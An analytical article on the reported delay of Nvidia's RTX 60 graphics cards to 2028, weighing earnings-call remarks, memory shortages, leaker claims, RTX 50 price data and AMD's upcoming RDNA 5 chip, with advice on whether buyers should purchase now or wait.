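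The August call was similar. In *Q2 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), neither Huang nor Kress discusses GeForce, and none of the eight analysts asks about it. This is some evidence that gaming matters little to investors, but it's weaker evidence about Nvidia's product plans, because executives use these calls mainly to explain what drives revenue and profit.

Kress did talk about memory at length. She described "extreme pricing conditions", said prices would be even higher next year, and lowered Nvidia's forecast for gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products. It had been about 75%, and she now expected 72 to 73% in fiscal 2028. She also said the AI build-out was a large part of the reason memory was scarce. Nvidia has therefore confirmed part of the press's explanation for the RTX 60 delay, that AI is making memory scarce and expensive. But Kress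 was explaining the company's margins and didn't connect any of this to a gaming launch.

On the same call, Nvidia said it expected revenue to grow about 70% in fiscal 2028, although customers' plans pointed to a doubling. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of that fiscal year, in January 2028. In November the company raised the growth forecast to about 75%. If Nvidia is right, until early 2028 AI customers will be waiting for almost any part that accelerators and gaming cards share.

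How much this affects RTX 60 depends on which parts are in short supply. A Goldman Sachs analyst asked Huang to rank the constraints, and Huang answered only that "our entire supply chain is challenged".

Kepler_L2 and kopite7kimi gave their 2028 dates three to four weeks after the call. They could have inferred from it when Nvidia might have parts to spare, and so reached 2028 without a source inside the company. There is no sign that either leaker did this, and kopite7kimi's phrase "postponed again" suggests a source instead.

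### The $390 billion of supply commitments

Nvidia has also promised to buy $390 billion of future supply, up from $279 billion three months earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing. The increase alone is about seven times gaming's revenue in its record year. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives a total of $540 billion, including commitments to customers.

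Most of the supply is evidently for AI. In August, Kress called the commitments essential for building Vera Rubin this year and next. Vera Rubin combines Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's own Vera processors. It brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to AlphaSense, more than gaming earned in all of fiscal 2026. That revenue covers entire systems, including processors and networking. Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia gave neither the number shipped nor an average price.

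Still, the total could include preparations for RTX 60. Even $5 billion for GDDR7 and gaming wafers would be little more than 1% of it, and the published total doesn't show how much Nvidia has set aside for GeForce. The commitments show that Nvidia can afford to reserve parts years ahead.

### Why deny one delay and ignore another?

Nvidia responds to some rumors. On 15 July 2026, Huang told reporters in Tokyo that reports of manufacturing problems delaying the next AI systems were "not true" (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*). Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied the RTX 60 leaks, but this doesn't necessarily mean they are true.

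The Vera Rubin and RTX 60 cases are too different for that. Data center customers had already ordered Vera Rubin and were putting up buildings for it, and investors were relying on revenue forecasts that assumed it would ship. Nvidia could have lost orders over a false report of a delay. It has not announced a release date for RTX 60, and nobody has ordered the cards yet.

Nvidia also has reasons to keep quiet whatever its plans are. If it promised new cards for 2027, some people would stop buying RTX 50 cards and wait. If it confirmed 2028, those people might buy now, but AMD would learn how long it had before Nvidia's next generation. If Nvidia denied every false rumor about unannounced cards, people would take its next silence as confirmation. Silence is about equally likely whether the leaks are right or wrong, so it is very weak evidence for or against a 2028 launch.

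### Since Huang's departure

In September, kopite7kimi hoped that "Jensen" would notice how keen gamers were. By the November results, Huang, who founded the company, had resigned as president, chief executive and board member. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) notes that these were the first quarterly results since he left. Kress is now interim chief executive as well as chief financial officer, and the board is considering internal and external candidates for a permanent replacement.

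Kress said in the November announcement that "our roadmap is on track", and AlphaSense reports that management called the transition business as usual. These remarks are little evidence about RTX 60, because Nvidia's published roadmap is mainly for data centers and the card has no official release date to miss. AlphaSense's summary also covers how Nvidia divides scarce products among data center customers, mostly according to whose buildings are ready, but doesn't mention GeForce.

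A new chief executive could still change the release date, because Nvidia can set it long after designing the chip. The 2028 leaks apparently described plans made under Huang. Kopite7kimi's more hopeful post on 1 December came after the change of chief executive, though nothing connects the two.

### Incentives without a decision

Nvidia's accounts are good evidence about its incentives, especially where they show profit as well as revenue. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, Nvidia reported an operating margin of 71% for the segment that includes its data center business and about 36% for graphics, which includes GeForce and workstation cards. If gaming had earned a 36% margin in its record year, its profit would have been about $5.7 billion. Nvidia as a whole made $77.5 billion in the October quarter, or about $6 billion a week.

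A year without new gaming cards would cost Nvidia much less than that $5.7 billion, since it would go on selling RTX 50 cards in the meantime. It can therefore afford to wait, but it also has the money to release new cards sooner. Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development in the July quarter, and in the following quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases. So a lack of money can't be what is holding up a gaming chip. Any conflict between gaming and AI must be over parts, factory capacity or engineers' time, and the accounts don't show how Nvidia divides these between the two.

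Nvidia's accounts would probably not reveal preparations for a launch either. Its inventory reached $32 billion by the end of July, and Kress attributed the latest increase to Vera Rubin. A few hundred million dollars' worth of RTX 60 chips would hardly be noticeable in that total.

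## What does a longer wait mean for buyers and for AMD?

If RTX 60 slips to 2028, buyers will have to rely for at least another year on RTX 50 cards, which already cost far more than they did at launch. Memory forecasts suggest that prices are unlikely to fall before then, so anyone who needs a card soon would gain little by waiting. AMD may release a new gaming chip before Nvidia does, but only one, and not for the top of the range.

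### What RTX 50 cards cost

The launch prices below come from Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026). The June and August prices are medians at Newegg, an American online shop, from Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%* (2026).

| Card | Memory | Launch | June 2026 | August 2026 | August above launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5050 | 8 GB | $249 | $300 | $315 | 27% |
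| RTX 5060 | 8 GB | $299 | $370 | $470 | 57% |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 8 GB | $379 | $470 | $530 | 40% |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $429 | $570 | $805 | 88% |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | $549 | $660 | $900 | 64% |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $749 | $1,100 | $1,100 | 47% |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $1,462 | $1,500 | 50% |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $4,300 | $4,700 | 135% |

The two versions of the RTX 5060 Ti differ only in memory. The extra 8 GB cost buyers $50 at launch and $275 by August, although the memory chips cost about $80 at August prices. Part of the demand comes from people who run AI models at home. 快科技's *5060卖4400不是顶！英伟达被曝缩减RTX 50系列显卡供货量* (2026) describes the 16 GB version as a card for local AI and puts its price increase in China at 70 to 80%. Gamers therefore compete with AI users in shops as well as for factory output.

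Prices kept rising in the autumn. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which checks the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries, reported on 2 November that prices had risen 35% in three months. The cheapest RTX 5050 went from $310 to $420 in one month in the US, but rose only a little in most of the other countries. Mears (2026), in *Are Any Nvidia GPUs Really Affordable In 2026?*, found the RTX 5060 at $449.99 in November. That is below the August median, but a single offer can easily be below the median even if prices haven't fallen.

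The RTX 5090's price is the hardest to determine. Connor (2026), in *GPU prices are now 28% above MSRP on average*, put it at 136% above launch on 1 September, or about $4,700, which agrees with the Newegg figure. Three weeks later, TechSpot wrote that the card often cost $7,000 to $9,000. In October it cost $8,500 on Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*. On 1 December, Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%*, cited an American listing above $6,200. So few cards are in stock that each of these figures may reflect only a few sellers.

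A November rumor went further, putting the RTX 5080 at $3,000 and the RTX 5070 Ti at $2,000, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia GPU price hike rumor suggests RTX 5070 Ti could end up*. The actual increases that month were smaller. The board partner Colorful raised the RTX 5080's price to Chinese distributors by about $420, according to Faisal. Adding that to the August median, on top of a 35% rise, gives roughly $2,450.

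Players have reacted badly. GamesRadar+'s *The RTX 5070 is creeping ever closer to $1,000* describes its writer as "in mourning", and a commenter on TechSpot's *Absurd GPU Pricing Update* (2026) saw no card worth upgrading to from an RTX 3080 Ti, even at launch prices.

### The reported supply cut

On 25 November TechPowerUp reported that Nvidia would send its board partners 20 to 30% fewer gaming GPUs from November to January. VideoCardz had spotted the claim on Board Channels, a Chinese forum for hardware distributors. The post covers only China and names no models. TechPowerUp thinks Nvidia may extend the cut to other regions, as it has done before.

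Nvidia had reportedly already cut supply by 15 to 20% in January. If both cuts applied everywhere and the second came on top of the first, partners would now be getting 32 to 44% fewer GPUs than at the end of 2025. But supply may have recovered in between. Shipments of desktop graphics cards in the second quarter were the highest since early 2022, according to figures from the market research firm Jon Peddie Research, reported by Tom's Hardware. The figures cover every brand, so AMD could account for some of the growth, but they are hard to reconcile with a deep cut by Nvidia that lasted all year.

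The Commercial Times gave demand for data center chips as a reason for the new cut. Taiwanese manufacturers told the newspaper that new orders for the B300, a Blackwell data center GPU, take 26 to 40 weeks to deliver, and industry sources expect the wafers saved on gaming cards to go to such chips. This is technically plausible because the B300 and RTX 50 dies are made with the same family of TSMC processes.

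Nvidia has not confirmed the cut, but it responded to a different rumor in October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* described a leaked factory notice that Nvidia would make no more RTX 5090 cards. Jeff Fisher, who runs the GeForce business, replied that the card "has certainly not been discontinued" (Lilly, 2026, *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?*), but admitted that supply was constrained. His reply came five weeks before the Board Channels story, so it isn't a denial of the November cut. Even if the RTX 5090 was still in production, hardly anyone may have been able to buy it, since it was missing from Nvidia's own online store at the time.

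Huang returned as chief executive in the week of the report, ending Kress's interim term, but 快科技 did not expect the supply of gaming cards to improve quickly.

Demand may be weakening as well. WinFuture's *Langsamer Tod der RTX-50-Serie* (2026) says GeForce prices had fallen slightly before the cut. 快科技 reports that PC sales in Asia and Europe have slowed since manufacturers raised their prices, and that PC inventories in North America have grown for several months. A supply cut would then help keep card prices up, whether or not Nvidia intends it to.

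Manufacturers are steering distributors toward the RTX 3050 and RTX 3060, which are two generations old. These cards use Samsung-made dies and older GDDR6 memory, so Nvidia can supply them without using its TSMC wafers or GDDR7. The usual RTX 3060 has 12 GB of memory, more than the newer and faster RTX 5060.

### The missing Super cards

Buyers could normally expect a Super refresh halfway through a generation. In the last one, the RTX 4080 Super launched at $999, down from $1,199 for the RTX 4080. The press expected the RTX 50 Super cards in early 2026, but Nvidia has not announced them. By July they were reportedly ready but on hold until 3 GB memory chips became cheaper.

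Those chips would take the RTX 5080 from 16 to 24 GB and the RTX 5070 from 12 to 18 GB. At the August price of $20 for a 2 GB chip, the eight chips on an RTX 5080 cost $160. If a 3 GB chip costs two to three times as much, according to the July report, eight of them cost $320 to $480. The extra $160 to $320 would be a serious problem for a card that has to sell for $999, but much less of one for a card that sells for $1,500, as the RTX 5080 already did in August. The cost of memory therefore explains why Nvidia can't offer the Super cards at the old prices, but not why it doesn't offer them at higher ones. A shortage of 3 GB chips, or a preference for putting them in professional cards, would explain that better.

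The refresh may still arrive under another name. The October notice about the RTX 5090 also announced a 24 GB RTX 5080 that would replace the 16 GB version and become the top GeForce card. A Super version would have the same amount of memory. Fisher's statement contradicts the part about the RTX 5090, which makes the rest of the notice less credible, but Moore's Law Is Dead had separately expected the Super cards in 2027. If Nvidia releases any new gaming card next year, an RTX 50 with more memory looks more likely than an RTX 60.

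### Buy now or wait?

How long a buyer would wait from December 2026 depends on which leak is right. The forecasts in the table are for memory, except the one from PC maker Acer, which is for finished PCs. TechSpot cites Acer's chief executive as one of the few optimists.

| Waiting for | Months | Forecasts for that time |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 60 in late 2027 | 7 to 13 | SK Hynix: shortage worse than in 2026. Acer: PC prices peak in mid-2027 and may then fall |
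| RTX 60 in 2028 | 13 to 25 | IDC: relief in the second half. Samsung: supply still tight |
| RTX 6060 in 2029 | 25 or more | SK Hynix: shortage until 2030. Sigmaintell: possible downturn |

Only Acer's forecast gives much reason to expect a cheaper card within a year. Tom's Hardware's *Best gaming GPU deals 2026* (2026) told buyers that current prices were probably the lowest they would see, "possibly for years going forward". The site earns commissions when readers buy through its links, so it has an interest in telling them not to wait, but most of the memory forecasts support the advice.

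New graphics cards also aren't usually cheapest at launch. In November 2025, eight months after the RTX 5070 came out, TechSpot (2026) found it in the US for $480, 13% below its launch price. By February it was back at $550. Someone who waits for RTX 60 might have to wait several more months for a good price, and in a shortage they may not get one. The RTX 5090 has never sold below its launch price in Tom's Hardware's records.

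A longer delay makes buying now more attractive because the buyer gets more use out of the card before something better appears. If someone buys an RTX 5070 for $900 and can sell it for half that when RTX 60 arrives, the card costs $450 to own. That is about $35 a month if RTX 60 arrives in January 2028, or about $18 if it arrives at the end of 2028. The resale value is a guess, but used cards currently hold their value well. Sellers still ask what Tom's Hardware calls exorbitant prices for RTX 40 cards, which Nvidia no longer makes.

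Memory matters more when a card has to last longer. An 8 GB card can already run short in new games at high settings, and lowering the texture quality is often the only remedy. A buyer on a budget who is waiting for an RTX 6060 might need today's card to last into 2029, and 8 GB may not be enough for that long. At August prices, the cheapest RTX 50 card with more than 8 GB was the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti at $805. The RTX 5070 cost $95 more and is considerably faster, but it has only 12 GB, so neither is clearly the better card to keep for years. Intel's Arc B580 launched with 12 GB for $250, but Tom's Hardware lists it as out of stock.

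People who already own an RTX card can get some of the benefit of an upgrade from software. DLSS, Nvidia's AI upscaling, renders a game at a lower resolution and uses a neural network to reconstruct the detail. In its "performance" mode at 4K, the card renders only a quarter of the pixels. Upscaling works on every RTX card, going back to the RTX 20 generation of 2018. Frame generation, which inserts AI-made frames between the rendered ones, needs an RTX 40 card or newer, and the version that inserts several frames at a time needs an RTX 50. The inserted frames make motion look smoother but don't make the game respond faster. DLSS also can't make up for too little memory, because the textures still have to fit.

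Someone with an RTX 40 card, or an RTX 30 card with enough memory, can wait for 2028 fairly comfortably. For someone whose card no longer runs the games they want to play, a year or two is a long time to wait for a product with no official date. Late 2027 is the worst date to plan around, because Kopite7kimi no longer expects a launch then and memory would probably be at its most expensive.

### AMD's next cards

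Kepler_L2 still expected one RDNA 5 chip, AT2, in 2027, with the rest of the generation slipping to 2028. According to the rumors that TechSpot collected, AT2 has 40 compute units, AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's SMs, and could compete with the RTX 5080. That would put it one tier above AMD's current top card, the RX 9070 XT, which is about level with the RTX 5070 Ti.

AMD's rumored card might have less memory than the RX 9070 XT, which has 16 GB. The rumored 192-bit bus takes six memory chips, or 12 GB with today's 2 GB chips. AMD could reach 18 GB with 3 GB chips, but those are the same expensive parts that are reportedly holding up Nvidia's Super cards.

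In January, Kepler_L2 expected AMD to launch after Nvidia. Under the September dates, AMD would launch this one chip before Nvidia, by anything from a few weeks to almost two years. Those dates may also explain why AMD's board partners gave Tweakers such different dates in June. Mid-2027 and early 2028 could both be right if AT2 launches first and the other chips follow.

On this schedule, AMD's largest RDNA 5 chip would come out in 2028, so no other company's card would rival the RTX 5090 before Nvidia replaced it. Kepler_L2 says the AMD chip has 12,288 cores and 32 GB of memory.

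### Is AMD gaining on Nvidia?

Jon Peddie Research has long shown Nvidia far ahead of AMD in desktop graphics card shipments, with 94% to AMD's 6% in the second quarter of 2025. But in September, TechSpot reported in a headline that Radeon, AMD's gaming brand, "beats Nvidia on Amazon and in Germany".

AMD could lead the shop charts and still have a single-digit share of the whole market, because the two measures cover different sales. Jon Peddie Research estimates how many cards manufacturers ship worldwide, including those that PC makers build into finished computers. The shop charts cover sales to individual customers at particular retailers, mostly to people who build or upgrade their own PCs. If such shops sold a tenth of all cards and AMD made half of those sales, they would amount to only 5% of the whole market.

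Shipment figures also run ahead of sales, because they include a card as soon as it leaves the manufacturer, even if it then sits in a warehouse. If Radeon is gaining, the gain should appear first in the shop charts. Those charts can also mislead, because a discount can put a card at the top for a week, and a shop that has run out of GeForce cards will sell more Radeons whatever its customers prefer.

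AMD's advantage with these buyers is price. The RX 9070 XT launched at $599, $150 less than the RTX 5070 Ti. TechSpot wrote in November that Radeon prices were now rising faster than GeForce prices, but that Radeon cards were still much better value.

### Can Nvidia wait because competition is weak?

AMD sells no card that matches the RTX 5080 or RTX 5090, so Nvidia could keep selling both for another year or two without falling behind. This lack of competition might explain the delay even if there is no shortage of parts.

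The launch history gives some support to the idea that Nvidia waits longer when AMD isn't competing at the high end. The two shorter gaps between GeForce generations, of about two years, ended in 2020 and 2022, when AMD was about to launch high-end cards. The two longer ones ended in 2018 and 2025, when AMD had no answer to Nvidia's fastest card. But the longer gaps exceeded the shorter ones by less than four months, and a launch in 2028 would make the next gap at least seven months longer still. The RTX 5090 is also a counterexample, because Nvidia launched it in January 2025 even though no rival card was expected. Even without competition from AMD, Nvidia normally needs new cards to persuade owners of its older ones to buy again.

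In a shortage, though, Nvidia doesn't need a new generation to attract buyers as long as it can sell every gaming card it makes for well above the launch price. If a customer buys from AMD instead, someone else will buy the Nvidia card. AMD can't take many of those customers anyway, because it has to buy memory and wafers in the same market. Weak competition is therefore more convincing as the reason Nvidia can put AI first than as a separate cause of the delay.

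It would stop being convincing if demand fell far enough for GeForce cards to pile up in shops, since each sale lost to AMD would then cost Nvidia money. AT2 could have a similar effect because it would challenge the RTX 5080, which has in practice become Nvidia's top gaming card because the RTX 5090 is so hard to find.

Even then, Nvidia has quicker ways to respond than launching RTX 60. It could cut the price of the RTX 5080, which sells for well above $999, or release the 24 GB version. Bringing RTX 60 forward would be much harder, because Nvidia had reportedly not yet sent the finished designs to the factory in the spring, and a new chip usually takes about a year from that point to reach shops. If AT2 arrives in 2027, Nvidia is more likely to respond with the Super cards than with an early RTX 60.
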